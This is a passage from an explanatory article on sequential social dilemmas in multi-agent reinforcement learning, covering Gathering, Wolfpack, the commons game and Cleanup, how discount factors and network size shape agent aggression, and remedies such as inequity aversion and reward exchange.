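4. They repeated this until the averages settled, which gave an *empirical payoff matrix* for each combination of settings.

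Suppose, with invented numbers, that two peaceful policies collect 50 apples each and two aggressive ones collect 30 each. When the two kinds meet, the aggressive policy collects 70 and the peaceful one 15. Then R = 50, P = 30, T = 70 and S = 15. Greed (T − R) is 20 and fear (P − S) is 15, so choosing between the two policies is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Most of the dilemmas Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering were of this kind. The greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples. The fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, which gives each some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never has that time. Wolfpack produced the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt, depending on the settings, and some settings produced no dilemma.

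The result depends on which policies go into the two sets. Finding no dilemma with one pair of sets does not rule one out, because a better attacker might exist that nobody trained. The sorting method can also distort the result. A policy that learned among plentiful apples may do badly on a barren map because the map is unfamiliar, but in the table its low score would appear to come from being peaceful.

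### When the agents fought and when they hunted together

Agents in Gathering fired more when apples grew back slowly and when hits removed the rival for longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. Where the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

In Wolfpack, a larger group reward and a larger capture radius both led to more joint captures. The wolves learned two ways of hunting together. In one, they met first and then went after the prey. In the other, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner before capturing it.

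In the 2017 experiments, the same learning algorithm produced fairly peaceful agents in some environments and aggressive ones in others, although neither agent's objective included the other's reward. These results don't support the common summary of this field that self-interested learners end up defecting. Geng and colleagues, for instance, write that such learners "inherently lack the incentive to cooperate", before they derive conditions under which cooperation benefits them.

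When apples are plentiful enough, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival, so the agents' peaceful behavior does not show that they overcame a dilemma. The experiments are better evidence that the environment determines whether self-interest leads to conflict than that self-interested learners can cooperate against their short-term interest.

### Why patient agents attacked more

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents' γ, and in both games agents with a higher γ defected more. This is surprising because a higher γ makes cooperation easier to sustain in the donation game, where Zhu and colleagues found that most language models donated more as γ rose.

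The test γΔV > c explains the Gathering result if we apply it to defecting instead of cooperating. In the donation game, c is what an agent gives up by cooperating, and any return comes later. In Gathering, an agent gives something up now by defecting, because it has to stop collecting apples, line up with a moving target and hit it twice. It then collects extra apples while its rival is away. So let c be the apples the agent gives up to attack, and let ΔV be the resulting increase in its later return. Attacking is worthwhile if γΔV > c, which is easier to satisfy when γ is higher.

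In a simplified example, two agents share a supply of one apple every five steps, so each collects 0.1 apples per step. An attack takes five steps, and the attacker collects nothing during that time. The rival is then removed for 20 steps, while the attacker collects 0.2 apples per step. Without discounting, the attacker gives up 0.5 apples and gains 2. With discounting, the amounts are as follows.

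| γ | Apples given up during the attack | Extra apples afterwards | Net gain from attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.16 | −0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 1.24 |

The threshold is about 0.88. Below it, the agent does better to keep collecting, even beside a rival that would never fire back. A longer removal lowers the threshold because it increases the gain without changing what the attacker gives up. If apples grew so fast that each agent was already collecting at top speed, the attacker would gain nothing from the extra apples at any γ. Leibo and colleagues give this as the reason that even patient agents did not learn to attack when apples were very abundant.

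In their definition, R, S, T and P are discounted returns, so γ also affects whether a game is a dilemma. In the example, an agent with γ = 0.8 has no greed because it gets less by attacking a peaceful rival than by leaving it alone. At γ = 0.99, it gets more by attacking, so it does have greed. Greater patience gives the agent a temptation it did not have before, rather than making it worse at resisting one.

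Patience could still have helped if attacks had led to retaliation, but retaliation requires memory, which these agents lacked. A higher γ therefore gave more weight to the later rewards of an attack, with no threat of retaliation to deter it. Agents with memory might react to γ differently.

Leibo and colleagues offer no equally direct explanation for Wolfpack, where the simple argument seems to predict the opposite result. A wolf that waits for its partner gives up a sure reward now for a larger one later, which a patient agent should be more willing to do. One possibility is that γ affects how hard the task is to learn as well as how much the agent values later rewards. Estimates of distant rewards are noisier, so a higher γ could make it harder to learn to hunt together, which is already the harder policy to learn in Wolfpack. But attacking is the harder policy in Gathering, so this explanation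 would predict less defection there, not more. The experiment cannot separate the two effects of γ.

Economists had reached a similar conclusion about patience two decades earlier. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) modeled conflict over time and found that agents waste more when they value the future more. Waste also rises with the effectiveness of conflict, which fits the finding that longer removals led to more firing. But larger initial endowments increase waste in their model, whereas agents in Gathering fired less when resources were plentiful. Tingley describes a related effect in bargaining. A side that expects to grow stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, so the more its opponent cares about the future, the more reason that opponent has to fight now.

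Work on learning agents since 2017 suggests that there is no general rule about how patience affects cooperation. In the donation game with a damaged environment that Geng and colleagues studied, the rewards of cooperating come later, so a higher γ supports cooperation. They conclude that cooperation depends on how well the agents' horizon matches the timing of the feedback. *Deterministic limit of temporal difference reinforcement learning for stochastic games* (2018) reports that Q-learners in a two-state Prisoner's Dilemma reached a highly rewarding, partly cooperative solution only above a critical γ, but cooperated less again as γ approached 1. When they started from random behaviour, they did not get close to that solution at any γ.

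None of these studies varied γ in Gathering, so they support the reasoning behind the 2017 result more than the result itself. Garrido-Merchán (2026) warns in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an experimenter who finds defection at one γ and cooperation at a higher one may only have located a threshold like the one for grim trigger, and learned nothing about the algorithm. Garrido-Merchán argues that published cooperation rates reflect γ and the agents' memory at least as much as they reflect the learning rule.

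### When a larger network makes peace or war

Leibo and colleagues also varied the size of the networks and the amount of past experience each agent stored to learn from. The table shows how each change affected defection.

| Change to the learners | Gathering | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|
| Higher γ | more | more |
| More stored experience | less | less |
| Larger network | more | less |

An agent that stores 1,000,000 steps of experience instead of 100,000 has more examples of how the other agent behaves. Leibo and colleagues suggest that this helps agents in Gathering dodge the beam more than aim it, and gives the wolves in Wolfpack more chance to learn to coordinate. Geng and colleagues found that smaller batches helped learners escape defection, but the two results do not conflict, because those batches were the rounds averaged in a single update rather than the experience an agent stored.

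Larger networks made attacks more common in Gathering and joint hunting more common in Wolfpack because these behaviours are harder to learn than the alternatives. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but has to track and hit a moving target to attack. In Wolfpack, an agent can ignore its partner if it hunts alone, but has to coordinate to hunt as a pair.

Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, so a researcher who knew only the payoffs R, S, T and P would expect the same change to the learners to have similar effects in both. The effects differed, which is the paper's strongest argument for studying whole games instead of only their payoff tables. The result also means that some of the peace in Gathering was due to a lack of skill. A small network that never learns to aim looks cooperative, but a better learner in its place would attack.

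The effect of network size fits poorly with how the team presented the work to the public. In a blog post, *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) describe trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics and say they could be used to test economic or traffic policies. If the right incentives were enough to make a trained agent a stand-in for a rational one, the size of its network would not matter. The paper is more modest and applies the model only to the part of cooperation that comes from habit.

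*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) tested much more capable programs in Gathering. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote the agents' policies as code and revised them three times in response to the results. Ten agents played on a larger map. When the models received only the average reward per agent, they wrote elaborate combat routines that wasted moves. When they also received measures such as equality and peace, they wrote code that divided the map into territories, and none of the agents fired. The total reward was almost the same in both cases. Gemini's agents together collected 4.58 apples per step with the reward alone and 4.59 with the extra measures, compared with 0.77 for a simple Q-learner.

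This does not show that skilled self-interested agents avoid attacking each other. All ten agents ran the same code, and the models' goal was to raise the average reward. Taking apples from another agent did not change that average, so an attack could only waste time. A test of self-interest would need to give each agent its own program, revised to raise only that agent's reward.

### Later versions of the definition

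The 2017 definition is still in use, though some later descriptions of it are narrower. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* describes sequential social dilemmas as games in which selfish acts bring immediate rewards and affect the group later. That fits overfishing but not Gathering, where a selfish agent gives up reward at first and gains later. The results on patience show why the definition should leave out timing, as the original does.

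It does assume that both agents have the same payoffs. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption and gives each agent its own R, S, T and P, which must still satisfy the inequalities. In one of its examples, two prisoners face the usual dilemma, but one has an earlier conviction that adds five years to every sentence. If that prisoner defects and the other cooperates, the defector serves five years and the cooperator three. Someone who compared only the sentences would think the defector was the victim. The paper therefore compares each agent's reward with the range of rewards that agent could get.

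Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, address the problem of deciding which policies are cooperative. Their definition of a social dilemma, which covers any number of agents, requires that an agent's switch to cooperation always raises the group's total reward. They judge how cooperative a group is by comparing its total reward with that of agents trained to maximise the total, rather than by counting beams or joint hunts. They also begin training with a single agent and add the others gradually, so that the agents know the environment before they face a dilemma. This makes it less likely that clumsy play will be mistaken for a feature of the game, a risk seen in the network-size results.

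Researchers can now create the two kinds of policy by instructing language models. In *OpenSocialJax*, a study that Leibo co-wrote, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) placed five copies of GPT-6-Luna in two games. They told some copies to care about the whole group and others to care only about their own score, and varied the number of each. In a game of harvesting apples that regrow, selfish copies scored higher than cooperative ones however many of the others cooperated, so the game has both greed and fear. In a game where apples grow only if someone cleans a river, a copy scored higher by defecting when the other four cooperated, but a lone cooperator scored higher than a defector did when nobody cooperated, so the game has greed without fear, as Chicken does.

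The instructions make policies much easier to sort. Leibo and colleagues gave every agent the same kind of objective, and both peaceful and aggressive policies emerged from training. Guo and colleagues instead asked the cooperative copies to value the group's total above their own score. Their payoffs therefore show that the games contain a dilemma, but not whether a self-interested learner would cooperate or defect.

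## The commons game: twelve agents harvesting a shared resource

Agents in Gathering could fight over apples but could not use them up, because each apple grew back after a fixed time. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) built a similar game, the *commons game*, in which an apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby. Agents that pick too fast can therefore leave themselves with nothing.

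The game is a commons dilemma, like those over fisheries, pastures and groundwater. Standard theory predicts that self-interested users will exhaust a shared resource, which economists call the tragedy of the commons. Many human communities avoid this by bargaining and agreeing on rules. The agents in this game can do neither, so they can learn to avoid it only by trial and error.

### The rules

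Twelve agents move around a grid and get a reward of 1 for each apple they collect. At every step, an empty spot may grow a new apple, with a probability that depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it.

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

A patch that the agents pick bare therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps and the map resets. Agents also have a beam, as in Gathering, but here a single hit removes another agent for 25 steps. The learners are independent Q-networks of the same kind as in Gathering, with γ = 0.99.

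### What it costs to leave an apple

Suppose five empty spots each have three apples nearby, and one of these apples is close to all five spots. While that apple remains, each spot has a 5% chance of regrowth per step, so together they produce a new apple about every four steps. If an agent eats it, each spot has only two apples nearby and its chance drops to 1%, so together they produce a new apple about every twenty steps. Over ten steps, the spots produce about 2 more apples if the agents leave the apple than if one eats it. Counting the apple they left, the agents then have about 3 more to pick.

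An agent that eats the apple gets 1 immediately, while an agent that leaves it gets a share of the 3 later. If all agents are equally likely to pick each apple, whether an agent gains by waiting depends on the number of agents.

| Agents | Expected share of the 3 apples | Net gain from leaving the apple |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.43 | −0.57 |
| 12 | 0.25 | −0.75 |

Leaving an apple is worthwhile for an agent only if γΔV > c. The agent gives up a reward of c = 1, and its own future gain ΔV is 0.25, so no discount factor γ up to 1 makes restraint worthwhile. Impatience has little effect here, since at γ = 0.99 a reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its value. Restraint doesn't pay off because the agent gives up the whole apple, while eleven twelfths of the benefit goes to the other agents.

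With twelve agents, an agent would gain from leaving an apple only if doing so yielded more than 12 later ones. That is possible for the last apple in a patch, because nothing more can grow there once it is gone. But sparing it helps only if all the other agents spare it too, and any of them can take it on the next step.

### One agent alone

Before training a group, Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, where an agent moving at random would sometimes eat every apple. The trained agent's harvest rose steadily, and it learned a route close to the best possible one, which left enough apples for the rest to grow back. The learning algorithm can therefore cope with the delay between picking too much and running out. If a group of these agents strips a map, a lack of skill or foresight is unlikely to be the reason.

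The control is imperfect because the group experiments used a much larger map. Willis and colleagues ran a closer comparison in Commons Harvest, a later version of the game, starting with one agent and gradually adding others. With two to four agents, harvests stayed good in all five runs. With five to seven, they collapsed, even though training had begun in smaller groups that kept the patches alive. They explain this with the same arithmetic as above, in which each agent's share of the damage shrinks as the group grows, until overharvesting becomes worthwhile. The total harvest was highest with a single agent.

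### Plenty, collapse and recovery

Perolat and colleagues then trained twelve agents together on an open map where no agent could exhaust the shared resource alone, but several easily could. Training went through three phases.

For about 900 episodes, apples were plentiful. At first the agents moved almost at random, which spread them out, and they picked whatever apples they reached. The group's total was already close to the highest it would ever be. Over time the agents learned to head for dense patches. They also learned not to use the beam, because removing a rival gained them nothing while apples were everywhere.

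Every agent had become better at harvesting, and from about episode 900 they were good enough to destroy the supply of apples. At the worst point, the last apples were gone about halfway through an episode, and the group collected less than half as many as it had when the agents moved at random.

The harvest began to recover at about episode 1,500. The agents had learned that when apples were scarce, they could remove a rival by firing at it and take the apples it would have eaten. They then began to fire when apples were less scarce, and later when there were plenty. The group's total harvest rose to slightly above its starting level, and the apples lasted for the whole episode.

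Fighting helped because it reduced the number of agents harvesting. If the group lands one hit every five steps and each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, about five of the twelve agents are absent at any time. The other seven harvest less than twelve would, so the patches have time to regrow. An attacker fires to get more apples for itself, and the benefit to everyone else is a side effect.

When Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. The recovery therefore depended on agents using the beam to remove one another. If they had just learned to leave apples on the map, they would have recovered without the beam too.

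### Four measures of a group

To track these changes, Perolat and colleagues defined four measures, which researchers still use.

| Measure | What it records | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | All agents' rewards added together, per step | Higher means more apples |
| Equality | 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality | 1 if all twelve collect the same, 0.08 if one agent gets everything |
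| Sustainability | The average step at which agents collect their apples | About 500 for a steady harvest over 1,000 steps, much lower if the apples run out early |
| Peace | The average number of agents in play | 12 if nobody is ever hit |

Efficiency is the collective welfare of earlier sections divided by the length of the episode. It was about the same at the end of training as at the beginning, with a dip in between. The agents had not learned restraint, since peace rose in the first phase and then fell steadily during the recovery, but efficiency alone could have suggested that they had. Sustainability was an early warning, because it was already falling in the first phase, while the total harvest still looked healthy.

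The other measures can also mislead when used alone. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) reports a run of a related game that scored a perfect 1 for equality because every agent did costly work and none of them ate.

### Exclusion and inequality

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It took over a small part of the map and drove the others away. It kept a healthy stock of apples inside its territory, while the other eleven stripped most of the remaining map. It also collected more apples than they did.

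The table above shows why this agent could hold back without losing reward. An agent that leaves an apple gets back 0.25 if it shares the patch with eleven others and 3 if it has the patch to itself. By keeping the others out, this agent had recreated the conditions of the single-agent control.

Perolat and colleagues then gave all twelve agents the beam again and varied the walls. On some maps, each region had only one entrance, which made it easy to defend. Other maps had extra entrances or no interior walls. Rewards were more unequal where regions were easier to defend, because the first agent to learn to guard one could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if all regions were equally productive, but never did if apples grew faster in one region. Learning first gave no such advantage on the other maps.

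Territories can exist without force. Perolat and colleagues point to human fisheries that divide up the water, and to a laboratory study in which people playing a similar game often cooperated by splitting the resource into separate areas.

### Can trial and error solve a commons problem?

Perolat and colleagues suggest that trial and error "may be a powerful mechanism" for sustainable use of a commons, and that it may sometimes be enough without advanced reasoning. The agents kept the apples growing without communicating, and nobody had programmed them to fight or defend territory. But they did this by reducing the number of agents using the commons, which was possible only because the designers had given them a way to do so. The harvest also recovered to only slightly more than the agents had collected when they moved almost at random.

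The group could have done better by fighting less. Perolat and colleagues compared policies that used the beam with policies that did not, in groups with different numbers of each. Late in training, an agent earned more by using the beam no matter how many others did, so the equilibrium was for all twelve to use it. But the average return was highest when only five did. The agents had replaced one social dilemma with another, in which the cooperative choice was not to use the beam.

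A two-agent version of the game illustrates how strong this temptation can be. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, an agent that stunned a peaceful partner and took all the apples earned about 0.9 per step, while the partner earned slightly less than zero. When both behaved this way, each earned 0.06.

More recent experiments suggest that self-interested learners fall far short of what a group could collect. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) trained seven agents with PPO in its version of the harvest game. On an open map, agents that maximised their own rewards reached a return of 67, compared with 420 for agents that shared a common reward. On a map with two rooms, each with one entrance, the figures were 71 and 338. The walls, which make exclusion easier, did little to help the self-interested agents. Part of the reason may be that apples regrow more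 slowly than in the 2017 game. An empty spot with one apple nearby has a 0.1% chance of regrowing an apple per step, instead of 1%.

The recovery has been hard to reproduce. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, saw it with Q-networks, but in a single run. Their PPO agents overharvested and never recovered, even with much longer training and different settings. Caftory and colleagues suggest this is because PPO learns only from recent play. Once every agent is overharvesting, PPO has only a depleted map to learn from, whereas a Q-network also learns from stored experience from before the resource was depleted.

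That cannot be the whole explanation, because Q-networks sometimes fail to recover as well. Wu and Silva (2026), in *Gossip Agents*, trained ten Q-network agents that could fire a beam. Their harvest peaked at about 67 apples each, then fell to about 50 and stayed there, although training continued past 5,000 episodes. These agents could see only five squares in each direction, while those in the 2017 game could see twenty squares ahead. The shorter view may have made rivals harder to hit, but Wu and Silva did not test this. Across the experiments, the collapse seems much more dependable than the recovery.

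### Paying agents to hold back

Agents can learn restraint if designers change what the agents maximise. Wu and Silva added a reputation system in which agents lost standing when others saw them take one of the last two apples in view, and gained it when they left such an apple alone. Firing at an agent in good standing also counted against them. Average harvests rose above 110 apples, more than double the average without the reputation system, and the agents fought less.

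In the donation game, a good reputation was valuable only because it led strangers to donate. Wu and Silva instead added each agent's reputation score directly to its reward. A perfect score was worth 1 at every step, as much as an apple, so over an episode a good reputation could be worth more than the whole harvest. The result shows that Q-networks can learn to hold back when they are rewarded for it, but not that they would do so if apples were their only reward. When reputations spread to everyone, the total harvest was highest but equality fell, perhaps because agents with bad reputations became targets for the whole group.

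Caftory and colleagues replaced the apple reward with one that a neural network had learned by comparing whole episodes with better and worse group outcomes. Their PPO agents then avoided the collapse. In one version, the network learned to give a smaller reward for an apple with no others around it, although nobody had programmed that rule. Penalties for unequal payoffs have also helped agents cooperate in a similar harvest game.

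A group that has learned restraint is still vulnerable to newcomers that have not. When Guo, Shi and colleagues mixed restrained and self-interested agents on the open map, a single self-interested agent ruined the harvest by taking the last apple in each patch. On the map with two rooms, ruining the harvest required more than one, because an agent that had emptied the first room still had to find its way into the second. Groups of language models have the same weakness. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues found that four models stripped an orchard even when a fifth showed restraint.

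It is less clear whether a newcomer gains by doing this. In the SocialJax experiments, an agent did better by showing restraint when all its partners did, which would make the game one of fear without greed, like the Stag Hunt. Willis and colleagues found that an agent earned more reward by overharvesting, whatever the others did. The two teams trained their cooperative policies differently, and a policy that leaves too many apples uneaten or backs away from a greedy neighbour will change the payoffs for both restrained and greedy agents.

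## Cleanup: paying to maintain a resource that everyone uses

In the commons game, an agent cooperates by holding back. Other shared resources also need upkeep, such as an irrigation canal that farmers have to clear every year. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) introduces a game called Cleanup based on this problem. Five agents share a map with an orchard in one area and a river in another. Apples grow in the orchard only if some agents leave it to clean the river.

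### The rules

Eating an apple gives a reward of 1, and cleaning gives nothing. At each step there is a 50% chance that new waste appears in the river, until waste covers 40% of it. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and at 40% they stop growing. Each episode starts just past this point, so nobody can eat until somebody has cleaned. Agents can also fine each other with a beam that subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's. Unlike the beams in Gathering and the commons game, it does not remove the target.

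Cleaning is a donation whose benefits arrive later and elsewhere on the map. Suppose a spell of cleaning takes as long as picking 4 apples and makes 10 more apples grow. If five agents share these equally, the cleaner gets 2 and the others get 8. In the test γΔV > c, c is the 4 apples the cleaner forgoes and ΔV is the 2 it gains later, so cleaning isn't worthwhile for it at any discount factor. An agent alone on the map would get all 10 apples, so cleaning would be worthwhile.

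When the river is so dirty that no apples are left, an agent gives up nothing by cleaning, so c is 0 and even a fifth of the new apples makes cleaning worthwhile. A self-interested agent may therefore clean a filthy river and go back to the orchard once apples appear, though it would do better still if another agent did the cleaning.

### The Schelling diagram

A full payoff table for five agents with two policies each would need 32 cells. Hughes and colleagues instead use a *Schelling diagram*, which plots an agent's return against the number of other agents that cooperate, with one line for cooperating and another for defecting. This assumes that only the number of other cooperators matters, not which ones they are. The table gives the points of such a diagram, with invented numbers.

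| Other agents cleaning | Return if it cleans | Return if it free-rides | Change in group total if it cleans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | +90 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 | +95 |
| 2 | 35 | 45 | +40 |
| 3 | 42 | 60 | +13 |
| 4 | 50 | 70 | +12 |

The lines cross between one and two other cleaners, so an agent gains by cleaning if at most one other agent cleans and loses otherwise. In equilibrium, exactly two agents clean and get 25 each, while three free-ride and get 45 each. If all five cleaned, each would get 50, but any one of them could get 70 by stopping. Like Chicken, the game involves greed but not fear.

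To draw the diagram for the real game, Hughes and colleagues needed both free riders and cleaners. They made free riders by removing some agents' ability to clean, and encouraged the others to clean by giving them a small share of the group's reward. The diagram confirmed that Cleanup is a dilemma, although its left end depends on the version of the game. In the seven-agent version that Willis and colleagues tested, a lone cleaner could not reduce the pollution, and the group's total reward jumped when a second agent joined in.

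### Two reasons why nobody cleans

Cooperation in Cleanup is difficult for two reasons. First, agents have an incentive to free-ride, which would affect even an agent that foresaw every consequence of its actions. Second, an agent may never learn that cleaning the river leads to more apples. It has to clean for many steps, walk to the orchard and wait before it eats anything, and meanwhile four other agents are changing the river and the apple supply.

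The two obstacles need different remedies. Aligning the agents' interests would address the temptation to free-ride, which better learning would not remove, but the agents would still have to learn what cleaning does.

Willis and colleagues found the learning obstacle without a true social dilemma in a game called Externality Mushrooms, where cooperating was in each agent's own interest. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents, so the eater gets only 0.4. But eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones also gets a share of the reward when others eat the new ones. Agents that trained in a full group from the start ate almost only red mushrooms, although each would have received more reward by switching to green. Agents that first trained alone, when a green mushroom gave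 them the full 2, learned to eat green ones and kept doing so as others joined.

Hughes and colleagues trained actor-critic agents in Cleanup and a harvest game. Each agent's critic estimates the return from each situation, and its actor becomes more likely to repeat actions that turned out better than the critic estimated. When the agents learned only from their own rewards, they failed to reach a good outcome for the group in either game.

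That failure probably came from both obstacles. If free-riding were the only problem, a few agents should still have cleaned, as in the table above. Some self-interested learners do clean in easier conditions. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, pairs of selfish agents ended up with one cleaner and one free rider in all ten runs. Willis and colleagues started their seven agents from a policy that could already clean and harvest. In a recording of the self-interested agents, three clean the river at the start of the episode, leave when apples appear, and return only when apples stop growing.

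### Envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues changed what the agents maximise. They adapted a model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt in which people dislike unequal outcomes. At each step, agent i receives not just its reward rᵢ but

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

The sums run over the other N − 1 agents. Since agents eat at different moments, the formula compares running totals of recent reward, e, instead of single rewards. Each step multiplies the previous total by γλ, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, and then adds the new reward. The α term penalizes an agent for being behind others, and the β term penalizes it for being ahead. Hughes and colleagues liken these penalties to envy and guilt. Their strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

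Suppose two cleaners have running totals of 0 and three free riders have totals of 10. A free rider with β = 0.05 is ahead of two agents by 10 each, so it loses 0.05 × 20/4 = 0.25 per step, or one apple's worth every four steps. It can reduce this loss by cleaning, which lets the others eat more.

A cleaner with α = 5 loses 5 × 30/4 = 37.5 per step to the envy penalty. If it fines one free rider, the free rider's total drops by 50 to −40 and the cleaner's drops by 1 to −1. This cuts the envy penalty by 8.75, to 28.75, so the fine is well worth it to the cleaner.

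Hughes and colleagues tested the two terms separately in both Cleanup and Harvest. Harvest resembles the commons game but has five agents and uses fines instead of removal.

| | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Guilt** | Large improvement when all five agents had it | Small improvement when all five agents had it |
| **Envy** | No improvement | Large improvement, even when only one agent had it |

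In Cleanup, two agents ended up doing most of the cleaning in groups with guilt. Envy did not help, because fining a free rider does not make cleaning more rewarding. In Harvest, the guilt signal was noisy because who was ahead depended on where the apples happened to be. Fines were easier to learn from because they arrived just as an agent overharvested. But they also destroyed much of the reward, and the agents' returns rose much less than the number of apples they ate.

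The timing of the penalties also mattered. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt penalty in Cleanup, its benefit disappeared. The envy penalty in Harvest led to effective policing only when it coincided with overharvesting. This is good evidence that the penalties made learning easier by turning a distant consequence into an immediate one. But the penalties also changed the agents' incentives, and these results don't show how much of the improvement came from each effect.

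The one-shot donation game isolates the effect on incentives. With b = 5 and c = 1, a lone defector gets 5 and its partner −1, a gap of 6. Guilt lowers the defector's payoff to 5 − 6β, which is below the 4 it would get by donating if β is above 1/6. In general, the threshold is

**β > c/(b + c)**

The much smaller β in Cleanup could still have an effect because the penalty is applied again at every step and compares totals built up over many steps.

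Donating is still the worse choice against a partner that defects, however, and envy widens the gap, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The penalties have turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Cleanup has a similar problem, because an agent with guilt has little reason to clean when nobody else is doing worse than it is. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt works in Cleanup because several agents already clean early in training, whereas agents in Harvest first learn to overharvest.

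### Does this solve the dilemma?

Agents with guilt or envy no longer maximise only their own reward, so their success does not show that self-interested learners can keep a river clean.

It is arguably still a solution. A designer who controls all the agents wants the river cleaned and may not care what makes them do it. Each agent still learns its own policy from its own experience, and the group collects more apples. Hughes and colleagues avoided a shared team reward partly because using one assumes away the question of why an individual would help.

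The objection is strongest when the agents have different owners, because an owner could do better by leaving guilt out of their agent and letting the other agents clean. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with guilt are "quite exploitable" and that nearly the whole group must have guilt. The owners then face the same dilemma when they decide what their agents should maximise.

This objection applies less to envy in Harvest, because one envious agent was enough. The other four maximised only their own reward and avoided overharvesting because they were fined for it. But someone has to supply the envious agent, which loses reward by issuing fines that benefit everyone.

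The formula also requires every agent to see every other agent's reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) argues that this information is available in simulations but rarely elsewhere. Different car manufacturers, for instance, have no reason to let their cars share objectives with one another. In the paper's method, each agent learns to predict its own reward and then estimates what it would have earned in another agent's place. This works best when all agents value the same things. Each agent also still needs to see the others' observations and actions during training.

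Mohamed and colleagues also point out that comparing past rewards is flawed because an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, even if apples are about to grow for it. They therefore add an estimate of future reward to each running total. In Cleanup, their agents with envy and guilt produced more than agents that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent got more than twice as much.

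### How much of its own reward an agent can keep

Willis and colleagues measure how far a game's incentives are from cooperation. Suppose n agents agree in advance that each will keep a share s of its own reward and divide the rest equally among the others. Agent i then receives

Rᵢ′ = sRᵢ + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards)

No reward is shared when each agent keeps all of its own (s = 1), and everyone receives the same amount, as with a team reward, when each of the n agents keeps only 1/n. The *self-interest level*, s*, is the largest share that agents can keep while each still does better by cooperating, whatever the others do, so when it is high, a little sharing is enough to make cooperation each agent's best choice.

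In the two-player donation game, a donor's own reward falls by c, of which it bears only sc. The partner gains b and passes on (1 − s)b. Donating pays if (1 − s)b > sc, which simplifies to

**s < b/(b + c)**

With b = 5 and c = 1, the limit is 5/6, so each agent can keep up to about 83% of its reward. At s = 0.8, a donor loses 0.8 and gets back 1, a net gain of 0.2 whether or not its partner donates. With b = 3, the limit falls to 75%, and it falls towards one half as b approaches c.

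The share each agent gives away at the limit, c/(b + c), equals the threshold for guilt. But reward exchange also removes the bad equilibrium, because agents share their rewards even when they are behind.

For games without a formula, Willis and colleagues estimated the level by experiment. They trained agents on their own rewards until the agents behaved selfishly, then lowered s in stages to find the largest s at which the group's total was not statistically worse than the best total measured. The three games come from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent test environments.

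| Game | Agents | Self-interest level | Weight on another agent's reward, relative to its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | about 2/5 |
| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | about 1/2 |
| Externality Mushrooms | 5 | none, as it is not a dilemma | – |

The last column is calculated from the formula. At s = 0.25, an agent in Clean Up keeps a quarter of the reward from each apple it eats and receives an eighth of the reward from each apple another agent eats. Exchanging rewards did not help in Externality Mushrooms, where agents were already better off cooperating.

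The difference between Commons Harvest and Clean Up is uncertain. Each estimate comes from five runs, and the result for Clean Up depends on the statistical cut-off. The group's total was 4,173 at s = 0.29 and 4,613 at s = 0.25, a difference with a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.1, but with the more common 0.05, both games would have had the same level. Agents that had not first learned to be selfish cooperated at a slightly higher s, so the level describes how much sharing it takes to get out of a bad equilibrium, which is more than the minimum that could work.

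Sharing also lets an agent specialise. In one run of Clean Up, an agent became a full-time cleaner and picked no apples, which would earn it nothing without reward exchange. If the group collected 4,613 apples at s = 0.25 and the other six agents picked equal numbers, the cleaner would receive about 577 and each of the others about 673.

Reward exchange differs from guilt because the agent actually receives the shared reward. If the transfers are binding, an agent that maximises its reward after transfers is still self-interested, but it needs a reason to sign the agreement. In the donation game, both agents have a reason, because they get 4 each instead of 0 if they sign. In a larger group, an agent might do better by staying out of the agreement while the others share rewards among themselves and keep the river clean.

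### Paying the cleaners directly

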